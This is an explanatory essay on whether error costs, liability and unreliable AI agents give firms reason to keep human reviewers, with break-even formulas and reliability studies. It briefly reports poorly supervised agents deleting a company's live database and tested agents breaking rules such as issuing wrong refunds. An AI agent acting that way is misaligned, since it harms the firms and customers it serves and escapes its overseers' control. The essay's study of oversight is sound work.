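# Reliability, liability and error costs as reasons to keep humans in AI decisions

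## The claim that removing people costs more than it saves

Companies, hospitals, banks and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions that their staff used to make alone. Some have a person approve what the system drafts. Others let the system act, and they review the results later or never. How much of the deciding they leave to people matters beyond the organisation, because staff can notice a mistake, refuse an instruction or stop a process that has gone wrong, and an organisation that removes them loses those safeguards.

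A customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for £40 back. With a *human in the loop*, the AI proposes a refund, and a clerk must approve it before any money is paid. With a *human on the loop*, the AI pays refunds by itself while a clerk watches and can block one or halt them all. Under *full automation*, nobody reviews the AI's decision in time to change it. A manager may check last month's refunds and find two hundred for kettles that worked, but she can no longer prevent those errors. One shop can mix these arrangements, with clerks approving refunds above £500 and the AI settling the rest, so the terms apply better to a kind of decision than to a whole company.

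### The worry

Suppose that every shop has clerks who decide refund requests with the help of good AI. The shops stay roughly level because the AI helps them all. Then one shop dismisses its clerks and lets the AI decide alone. That shop now answers in seconds at any hour, spends less on wages, and can handle ten times as many requests without hiring anybody. Unless it loses as much elsewhere, its rivals must copy it or shrink. In lending, drug design or the running of an entire firm, the same move might give one actor a lead that nobody who kept people could close. An actor that removes its people from decisions while its rivals keep theirs is called a *defector*.

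In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described a race between people working with AI and AI systems acting alone (Narayanan 2026). He thinks people can win it, because AI is a tool and a better tool makes its user better as well. That holds only while the user still adds something. Narayanan has granted that in chess a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it, though he regards chess as unusual because most work does not reward such speed. He may be right, but the worry would remain even if an AI acting alone only did about as well as a clerk using AI, provided it worked faster and for less money.

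### The reply, and what it concedes

The usual reply is that the defector will lose more than it saves, because AI systems fail unpredictably, the owner has to pay for the damage, insurers withdraw cover and customers leave. A sensible actor therefore keeps people without being ordered to. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor gave the clearest general statement of this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, is a transformative technology that spreads over decades and that people can keep under control. Their follow-up five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), tried to correct the misreading that "normal" means mundane.

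Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They expect market forces to be the main cause, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", but they add that regulation can and should strengthen both organisations' ability to keep people in control and their need to do so. They support the prediction more with a mechanism than with data. Firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger jobs from end to end, since every handover to a person slows the work. But a system that runs end to end is harder to follow and steer, which raises the risk of accidents, and the two expect this risk to hold firms back.

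Clerks may still stop approving refunds one by one. Narayanan and Kapoor define human-in-the-loop control as a person reviewing and approving every AI decision or action. They call this an extreme and write that it loses much of the benefit of automation in most settings. Either the clerk starts clicking "approve" without reading, or the shop is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". The second outcome is a small example of the original worry that competition will push people out of decisions. Two of its best-known critics therefore accept that worry for the strictest form of human involvement.

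What they rely on lies between approving everything and leaving everything to the machine:

- Auditing, before launch and at intervals afterwards. The shop tests the AI on old refund cases and samples its decisions each month.
- Monitoring in real time. A clerk gets an alert when refunds for one product suddenly triple.
- Fail-safes and circuit breakers. If the order database goes down, the AI pays nothing, and if total refunds pass a set sum in an hour, payments stop until someone has looked.

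They also mention systems that refer uncertain or risky cases to a person, and designs that keep actions reversible. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) need more than humans in the loop. Passi and Singh organise their account of oversight around auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering.

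The concession makes the reply easier to defend, because a shop with one clerk watching a thousand refunds runs nearly as fast and as cheaply as a shop with none, so the defector gains little by dismissing the clerk. It also makes the reply less comforting, because a monthly audit is compatible with full automation, since the auditor arrives too late to change any decision. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that organisations will keep control of AI, while people take part in almost none of the individual decisions. The remaining checks also have to pay for themselves, which the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu doubt, since they expect firms to find it profitable to deploy unverified work.

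### Who bears the errors

An error-prone system is bad for business only if the errors cost the business something. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this in the essay's section on risks, where they call races to the bottom on safety extremely common across industries and list American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation as examples. Companies in those industries could push the cost of poor safety onto other people, and customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was. Narayanan and Kapoor say the races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost.

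This is in tension with the forecast about market forces. An owner could make good money from an unsafe steamboat as long as passengers and crew bore the losses. The two passages are consistent only if the forecast is limited to cases where whoever makes an error suffers for it fairly soon. Narayanan and Kapoor make roughly this distinction between transport and social media. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once (they think the record of driverless-car companies supports this). With social media algorithms, researchers still dispute which harms the product caused, and market forces arguably failed to align the companies' revenues with the public good. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

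The refund shop's AI makes both kinds of error. When it pays a false claim, the shop loses £40 and will eventually notice. When it refuses an honest claim, the customer loses £40, and many customers will let it go. A shop that watches only its own accounts has a reason to fix the false payments but little reason to fix the wrongful refusals, which may even raise its profits for a while.

The reply doesn't cover every actor. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a company might be so large that its bankruptcy would come too late to prevent the damage. They also exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They see little reason for countries to race over civilian uses, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them, and they point out that nuclear power never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But the military exclusion is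 large, because a state at war probably cares less about lost customers and lawsuits than any company does, and it may have more to gain from speed.

### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the argument. In early September 2026, *At a glance*, a list of their essays, still placed the 2025 essay first among their foundational work, and they are expanding that essay into a book. But in their 2026 writing they rely less on markets and more on law and deliberate choice.

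The June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) examines a profession where AI is far advanced and few regulations stand in the way. This makes software a fair test of whether firms keep people when nothing requires them to, and it seems they mostly do. Narayanan and Kapoor found another cause, often financial pressure, behind every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined. They also cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. AI therefore has some effect on employment, through hiring more than through dismissals.

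Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that people still decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. In one study of 100,000 developers that they cite, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They take the difference as a sign that human work remains the bottleneck. That may well be right, but it would also give firms a strong reason to defect. If people's checking and deciding is what limits an eightfold increase in code to a 30% increase in releases, a firm that could safely skip those steps would gain an enormous advantage.

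The argument then depends on the word "safely". They argue that AI is currently so unreliable that a team would risk its own survival by shipping critical code it had not fully tested and understood. They cite a dataset in which code written with little or no human supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone, but they warn that the developers in it were volunteers and that it cannot support strong conclusions. If the technical barriers do fall, they write, society can still choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy, and liability law and sector-specific rules already supply much of the restraint. Unlike the argument about business sense, this one gives a reason why people could stay in control after errors have become rare, but it depends on legislators and courts continuing to want that.

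They also address the objection that human supervision is too expensive to last. They respond that stories of badly supervised agents deleting a company's live database spread because such carelessness is unusual. This is a weak answer, because the news would look the same if unsupervised use were common and only the disasters were rare. They partly concede this by counting the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work among the most critical gaps in current knowledge.

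In his July talk, Narayanan said that technical limits for now allow an agent only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people. He hopes that reliability will improve and automation will become easier. In the longer run, he said, keeping AI from acting alone will take policy and politics. He called a future in which AI systems own and run companies dystopian, even if those systems do what people intended. That is a reason to prevent such companies, but it doesn't show that they would lose money.

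*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay by the same two authors, points to another limit. Much of their case for slow change rests on how long organisations take to build products, rearrange work and satisfy regulators, but they observe that an attacker can cause harm without doing any of that. Against attackers they rely on resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids. The commercial penalties in the reply work only on an actor with a business to protect.

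### Three versions of the claim

"Rational actors will keep their people" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The strongest version of the claim, the market version, is that actors will keep people in AI decisions whatever the law says, because errors damage their own operations and drive away customers. The 2025 forecast comes closest to this version. If it is true, an actor that removes people will lose out even in a country without working courts. The market version would be doubtful if firms that nobody can sue ran unsupervised AI and prospered.

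The liability version claims only that actors keep people where courts make them pay for the harm their AI does. How many people they keep then depends on how much of the loss they bear. A shop has less reason to employ a clerk if it can pass the loss to its customers or its software supplier, or if it has too little money to be worth suing. The history of steamboats and meatpacking supports this version much better than it supports the market version.

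Or actors may keep people for now and remove them later, once the AI makes few enough mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view when they describe how organisations trust a system with consequential work only after it has done well on less consequential work, because a system that keeps doing well will keep earning trust. This concedes most of the worry, since people are still removed, but later. The timing does matter. If all the shops dismiss their clerks in the same year, the clerks are gone but no shop pulls far ahead. If one shop does so several years before the others, it gains the lead that the worry describes.

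The phrase "without being forced" can only mean that no rule requires a human, because liability is itself a legal rule. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the regulatory strategies, next to standards, inspections and labelling, and a shop that pays damages under a court order is acting under force. A law could require a clerk to sign every refund above £500, whereas liability only requires the shop to pay damages and lets it find the cheapest way to keep them low, which might be a clerk, a better model or an automatic limit on payments. If the automatic limit is cheaper, the shop can let the clerk go without breaking any law.

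## When a human check pays for itself

A bookkeeping service uses an AI to read and pay the invoices its clients receive. The AI occasionally misreads an amount or pays the wrong company. The service can let every payment go out unchecked or have a bookkeeper check each one first. If no law requires the bookkeeper, the service has a financial reason to keep her only when her checks save it more than they cost. Six quantities are enough to calculate whether they do.

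### The rule

Suppose first that nobody checks. The *error rate* (p) is the chance that the AI gets a given payment wrong. The *harm* (L) is the total damage one error does, whoever bears it. The service may not bear all of it, so the *liability share* (λ) stands for the fraction it ends up paying: 1 if it refunds the client in full, 0 if it refunds nothing. An error may also cost the service future business, and the average loss of that kind per error is the *lost custom* (R). One error therefore costs the service λL + R, and one payment costs it on average:

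running the AI + p × (λL + R)

With a bookkeeper, each payment costs an extra c, the *review cost*, which covers her time and the delay she causes. In return she notices and corrects a fraction d of the errors, the *catch rate*, so only the remaining 1 − d still do damage. The average cost becomes:

running the AI + c + (1 − d) × p × (λL + R)

The cost of running the AI is the same in both lines and drops out. The second line is the cheaper one, and the bookkeeper is worth keeping, when

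**d × p × (λL + R) > c**

The left side is what an average check saves the service, and the right side is what the check costs. The case for keeping a reviewer is stronger when errors are more frequent or more costly, when the service bears more of the liability or loses more business over them, and when she catches more of them. Because the terms multiply, one very small term can make checking pointless. For example, a bookkeeper who spots every mistake saves her employer nothing if the clients bear the whole loss and never leave.

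*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives almost the same rule from a mathematical model of work waiting in a queue. In the model, a reviewer examines an AI draft only if the chance of an error exceeds the cost of her time divided by the product of her review's effectiveness and the cost of an error that escapes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a version for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A check pays for itself in that version if it lowers the chance of a wrong result by more than c/L, which is the rule above for a firm that bears all the harm and loses no customers.

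### A worked example

If the AI gets 2% of payments wrong, each error costs the service $500, and the bookkeeper catches 70% of the errors, then a check saves an average of 0.7 × 0.02 × $500 = $7. This assumes the service refunds its clients in full and loses none of them. Each check costs $5, so the service keeps her and saves an average of $2 per payment. Over 10,000 payments, she costs $50,000 and prevents 140 of the 200 errors, saving $70,000 in error costs.

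That margin is thin. Checking stops paying for itself when the AI's error rate falls below about 1.4%, which is $5 divided by 0.7 × $500. If a better AI gets only 1% of payments wrong, a check saves $3.50, less than its $5 cost, and the service lets the checker go. The saving may shrink even faster, because human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a finding that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws on. If her catch rate also fell to 50%, a check would save only $2.50.

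If the error rate is again 2% but the contract limits refunds to half of each loss, the check saves the service only $3.50. That is less than the check's $5 cost, so the service drops it, even though it would have prevented $7 of damage, including $3.50 borne by clients. Firms avoid paying for part of the harm they cause in many ways besides contracts, and each lowers λ.

Lost business can reverse the decision. If one error in ten drives away a client whose future business is worth $2,500, then R is $250, an error again costs the service $500, and the check again saves $7. Losing clients imposes a cost on the service that the contract does not. But clients will leave over an error only if they notice it, blame the service for it and have another provider to go to.

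The amount at stake matters as much as the error rate. With the same 2% error rate and 70% catch rate, checking a £40 refund in the online shop saves 56p on average, which is less than it costs to have a clerk open the customer's file. Checking a £500 refund saves £7 on average, which can justify having clerks approve only the large refunds.

### Costs that the simple rule hides

The cost of a check, c, varies with workload. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute the reviewer spends on one draft delays everything queued behind it, so a check costs more when the team is busy. When they made risky drafts more common and kept everything else the same, the queue grew, and the minimum error risk that justified examining a draft rose from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore let more doubtful work through just when there was more of it, though she was neither lazy nor overtrusting. The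 result comes from chosen parameters, and nobody has yet observed it in a real office, but some rise in the threshold seems hard to avoid. If the month-end rush raises the cost of a check from $5 to $8, the bookkeeping service should stop making checks that save $7.

Uncaught errors cause delays too, because someone has to repair them later. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task took staff an hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with AI, including repairs. Because an occasional long repair held up everything else, work still waited longer with AI unless the manual team would have been busy more than about three-quarters of the time. A firm that looks only at average handling time will underestimate the delay errors cause and check too little.

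Reviewers also introduce errors. Lonkar wants firms to count the correct outputs that reviewers needlessly change, separately from the machine errors they fix or miss. This matters a lot in the worked example, because 98% of the payments are correct to begin with. A bookkeeper who spoils 1% of those, at $500 each, costs an average of $4.90 per payment, which cancels most of the $7 she saves. The service breaks even on her only if she spoils no more than about one correct payment in 245.

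The rule also compares the bookkeeper's check only with no check. The service might have a second AI check the payments for ten cents each. If it caught 40% of the errors, it would save $4 per payment, and only 1.2% of payments would still be wrong when they reached the bookkeeper. Her check would then save $4.20, less than its $5 cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)*, Catalini, Hui and Wu give a reason to expect the pressure on human checks to grow: the cost of automating work falls quickly, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They also warn that an AI checking another AI may have the same blind spots, in which case the firm's confidence would increase more than its accuracy.

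AI checkers don't apply the rule very precisely either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which one AI model reviewed drafts by another. The instructions counted looking up one figure as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours. Checking everything took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. The reviewing model checked more as the stated error rate rose, and it switched near the break-even point, but almost every review checked either everything or nothing, even though partial checks would have had some value. In a small comparison of 20 document packets, a weaker model with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model working alone, and no errors escaped in either arrangement. That sample is too small to show much about rare failures. Still, a firm can lower p by buying a better model instead of adding a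 reviewer.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

So far the bookkeeper has looked at every payment, which wastes most of her time. Suppose the AI can flag the 20% of payments it is least sure of, and these contain 80% of the errors. She now checks one payment in five, so checking costs an average of $1 per payment. She catches 70% of the errors in the flagged payments, which saves 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.02 × $500 = $5.60 per payment. The service gains $4.60 per payment, compared with $2 when she checked them all.

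The table shows how much longer checking survives in this form. Lost custom is zero throughout.

| Error rate and liability | Saved by checking every payment (cost: $5) | Saved by checking the flagged fifth (cost: $1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, service pays all the harm | $7.00 | $5.60 |
| 1% wrong, service pays all the harm | $3.50 | $2.80 |
| 2% wrong, service pays half | $3.50 | $2.80 |
| 1% wrong, service pays half | $1.75 | $1.40 |
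| 0.5% wrong, service pays half | $0.88 | $0.70 |

Checking every payment is worth the cost only in the first row, while checking only flagged payments is worth it in all but the last. When the service bears all the harm, checking flagged payments remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below about 0.36%, a quarter of the earlier limit.

This works because the rule applies to each payment as well as to the average. Among flagged payments, 8% are wrong and a check saves $28. Among the rest, 0.5% are wrong and a check saves $1.75. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a version of the rule that Chow published in 1970, in which a program that sorts things into two classes should decline to answer when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of declining. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the program answers only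 when it is more than 80% likely to be right. It answers at both 88% and 96%, so it doesn't need an exact estimate of its chance of being wrong, only whether that chance is below 20%. Later researchers trained programs to answer cases and to choose which to hand over at the same time, a method called learning to defer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes the cost of the review and the expert's own error rate in the break-even point.

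The flags don't have to be very good for selective review to pay. With 1% of payments wrong and full liability, checking the flagged fifth pays as long as it contains at least 29% of the errors, compared with 20% in a random fifth. But how well models flag their own errors varies, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent returned a verdict and a stated confidence, and a policy then determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, the system built on GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while the one built on Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%.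 A hospital choosing by accuracy would have picked the system that takes up more of its clinicians' time. Both shares are also well above the fifth in the worked example, for a target that many hospitals would find too low, so selective review may save much less labour on hard tasks than on invoices.

An AI cannot flag errors it cannot recognise. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, it still missed the other kinds. A firm that wants to learn about such errors has to check some unflagged cases, even though this goes against the rule, because the rule depends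 on an estimate of p that can only reflect errors someone has found.

Selective review also misses more errors. Of the 200 errors in 10,000 payments, the bookkeeper now catches 112 instead of 140. The service saves $40,000 in checking and pays $14,000 more for errors, for a net saving of $26,000, and its clients lose nothing if it refunds them in full. It also needs about a fifth as many bookkeepers, because a human checks only one payment in five and the rest are fully automated.

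### Why the last few per cent are dear

The rule takes the error rate as given, but a firm can also spend money to lower it. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, asked how far a firm should lower it. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne and IBM, let firms choose between leaving a task to people, giving it all to AI (full automation), and splitting it between AI and people (partial automation).

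More training data, longer training and larger models all make an AI system more accurate, but each addition helps less than the one before. In the paper's experiments with image recognition, a small system could replace about 80% of the human work in a simple two-way choice, such as defective or sound. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the model size replaced about 91%. Each further step towards 100% costs more but does not save more in wages. The firm therefore stops improving the system when another dollar spent on accuracy would save less than a dollar in wages, and people do the remaining work.

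Li and colleagues measured what remains using *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. They assume that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a worker has to remove. With 500 equally likely species, the uncertainty starts at about 6.2. If the job requires reducing that to 0.5 and the AI reduces it to 2.0 (both invented figures), the AI has done 4.2 of the necessary 5.7, or 74% of the work. The zoologist does the rest by choosing among the few species still in question.

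Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks in 263 American occupations that people do partly by eye. They took the normal error rates for each task from a survey of 3,778 people, with about ten answers per task on average. They call the respondents domain experts, though these were online panel members who said they knew the occupation. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgments each task involves, and researchers checked its estimates.

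When every firm had to build its own system, only 10.8% of the pay for this visual work was worth automating, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. The larger share for partial automation fits the idea that the cheapest arrangement often includes people. But the other 89.2% stayed with people because the AI was too expensive to build. Engineering alone cost an estimated $3.5 million per system over five years, based on one IBM forecasting project, and more than 99.99% of firms had no task worth that much.

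The result reverses when firms share a system. If one system serves every American firm with the same task, the $3.5 million hardly matters, and 99.6% of the pay becomes worth automating, 95.8% of it through full automation. Even sharing within a single industry group brings the total to 96.7%. At that scale, AI could take over 24% of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation, but about 6% of zoologists', all of it through partial automation, because they have to tell hundreds of species apart. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often a lasting outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support that for firms that build their own systems but mostly contradict it for firms that buy a shared service.

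### What the model leaves out

Li and colleagues count only wages saved and leave payoffs that depend on errors to future work. Errors enter their model only through the accuracy a task requires, which they set at the level workers normally reach. Once the AI reaches that level, it can take over the task in the model, whether a mistake would spoil a photograph or injure a patient. Suppose that bookkeepers and the AI both get 2% of payments wrong. In the model, the AI can then take over completely. But by the rule at the start of this section, a bookkeeper who checks the AI's payments still saves $7 at a cost of $5, because the bookkeeper catches some of the AI's errors. The model therefore probably understates the case for keeping people where errors are expensive and the firm has to pay for them.

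The worker in the model also has a different job from someone who checks the AI's output. She does the part of the task that the AI leaves unfinished, and may never look at the part it has finished. A firm could automate 93% of a task, keep a person for the other 7%, and have nobody who would notice errors in the automated part.

### General models

Li and colleagues measured their cost curve on one type of image-recognition model, which they retrained for particular tasks. They did not estimate a curve for language models, but they expect the same logic to apply because those models also improve more slowly as they grow.

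A firm that rents a general model may not face such a curve, because the developer pays for the improvement and spreads the cost over all its customers. When the next version makes fewer mistakes with invoices, the bookkeeping service pays only for some testing and perhaps a higher fee, not for training. Li and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell models by use, and a footnote says that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" on reasonably simple visual tasks. For work that general models already do well, their economy-wide result is probably a better guide than the 10.8%.

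Diminishing returns still apply to harder work. In Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits, agents running on general models got more than a quarter of the cases wrong. A hospital can't simply pay its supplier for a model that is slightly more accurate on kidney injuries. It can wait for a better model, pay to adapt one itself, or pay for clinicians' time to improve accuracy. The last option keeps people involved until a better model arrives.

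How long that lasts depends on both p and L. Suppose the error rate of the bookkeeping service's AI starts at 2% and halves every year, nothing else changes, and the service bears all the harm. Checking every payment stops being worth the cost after one year, and checking only the flagged fifth does after three. If the service bears half the harm, even checking the flagged fifth stops being worth the cost after two years. But a firm with such a reliable AI will be tempted to trust it with larger payments. At an error rate of 0.25% and $5,000 per error, checking every payment saves $8.75 per check on average, which again exceeds the $5 cost.

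## How often autonomous systems fail, and how predictably

The error rate p in the break-even rule is an average, and two AI systems with the same average can differ greatly in how well they suit a business. Suppose both get 2% of the bookkeeping service's payments wrong. One fails on handwritten invoices and almost nowhere else, so the service can send those to the bookkeeper and let the rest go out. The other can pay one invoice correctly and get an identical one wrong. Its errors could be in any payment, so the service has to check them all or accept the losses. From the 2% alone, the service also can't tell whether to expect many small overpayments or an occasional emptied account.

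### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure these differences. The team of six works at Princeton and includes Narayanan, so two of its members had already argued that unreliable AI gives firms a reason to keep people. That makes the results that go against the argument at least as interesting as those that support it. The team took its approach from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers treat reliability as several separate properties:

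- *Consistency*: the agent gets the same result when it does the same task again under the same conditions.
- *Robustness*: it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or a customer words the request differently.
- *Predictability*: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- *Safety*, in a narrow sense: when it fails, it does limited damage.

They split these into twelve measures. The one for consistent outcomes is the easiest to follow. Each agent does every task several times, and p̂ is the share of those runs in which it succeeds at a given task. With T tasks, the outcome consistency is:

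**C = (1/T) × the sum over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²**

A task scores 1 if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent gets it right half the time. Suppose two agents each handle ten refund requests five times. Agent A gets eight of the requests right every time and the other two wrong every time, while Agent B gets each of the ten right in four runs out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but A scores 1 and B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The shop can learn which two kinds of request to keep away from A, but it can't do this with B, because B's errors are spread evenly across all ten. If B's chance of success is 80% on each attempt, it will handle the same request correctly five times in a row only about 33% of the time.

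The team measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions by its normal accuracy. An agent that normally handles 80% of requests correctly, but only 60% after someone rewords them, scores 0.75.

Selective review needs both parts of predictability, calibration and discrimination. A well *calibrated* agent is right in, for example, 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that reports 80% for every case and is right 80% of the time is calibrated and still doesn't help a clerk choose which cases to check. The clerk also needs *discrimination*, which means the agent reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

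Rabanser and colleagues calculated an agent's safety score by multiplying the chance that it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that causes a catastrophe in one task out of a hundred would still score 0.99, so they left safety out of their overall reliability score and reported it separately.

### What fifteen models did

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, had 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web, handles files and reasons through several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the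 team used only the other 26. Each agent did every task five times. In further tests, the team reworded the instructions in five ways, gave the agents' tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when someone rephrased the instruction.

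Other results were better. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common in all models was a wrong charge or refund, which would worry the online shop. Discrimination generally improved in the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. Selective review may therefore get easier for structured work such as refunds but stay hard for open-ended work.

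The way consistency is measured may explain some of the flat trend. An old model that fails a hard task in all five runs scores 1 on that task, while a new model that solves it in three of five runs scores 0.04. The new model scores lower even though its users are better off, unless its failures do damage. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective. They also note that their two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do in practice, that they used only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each set, and that another AI model judged the rule violations. They removed deliberate randomness from the models' output where they could, which may make the agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

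The tests are also too small to reveal rare failures. Twenty-six tasks done five times make 130 runs. Even if an agent broke no rule in any of them, and the runs were independent, its true violation rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 requests a month for a shop would commit about 230 violations a month.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does alone. If it succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest, it may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because an assistant's user can catch errors before they take effect. They think this is why programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants that were still unreliable. The general point is sound, but whether 90% is acceptable depends on how much is at stake. A firm could rationally let an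 unreliable agent handle small refunds alone.

### How errors add up over long tasks

Firms would like to hand over work that takes a person a day or a week, as well as tasks that take a few minutes, such as refunds. Small error rates compound over longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes has only a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task correctly.

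METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures how agents do on tasks of different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the agent usually finishes much sooner. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours.

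Half of all attempts failing is far too many for most businesses. To see what a 16-hour horizon might mean at higher standards, suppose that the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of the task, and that any failure is final. Its chance of success on a task of t hours is then 0.5 raised to the power t/16. That comes to a 4.2% chance of failure in each hour, and the longest task it can do shrinks quickly as the standard rises:

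| Success required | Longest task, at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

METR measured a shorter 80% time horizon for Mythos Preview than the table gives. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts it at just over three hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four. With either figure, the agent fails at shorter tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

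One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore depended on the task rather than on chance, which helps a firm that can tell in advance which tasks the model will fail.

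Success rates that fall off even on short tasks are a problem for anyone who needs very high reliability. METR fits a smooth curve to its results, and a curve of that type that passes through 50% success on 16-hour tasks and 80% on three-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. If the 80% figure is four hours, the curve reaches 99% at about ten minutes. These are extrapolations, and METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. There is therefore no good measurement at the level of reliability a firm would want before letting an agent handle anything expensive alone.

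The gap between the measured and calculated figures may not be real. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in its estimates of task length might cut the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60% or a rise of 0% to 50%. The middle estimates would give Mythos Preview horizons of about 11 hours at 50% and 3.7 hours at 80%, close to the 3.6 hours that a constant failure rate predicts from the 11-hour figure. METR made these estimates before it published a figure for Mythos Preview, so they may not apply to that model, but they show how uncertain the current figures are.

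The 16-hour estimate is also uncertain. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person that long, so few tasks can test a very capable model. METR warns that all measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so it gives only a lower bound. The problem began with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

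### How fast the failure rate is falling

The trend matters more to the argument than any one model's horizon. METR found in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate.

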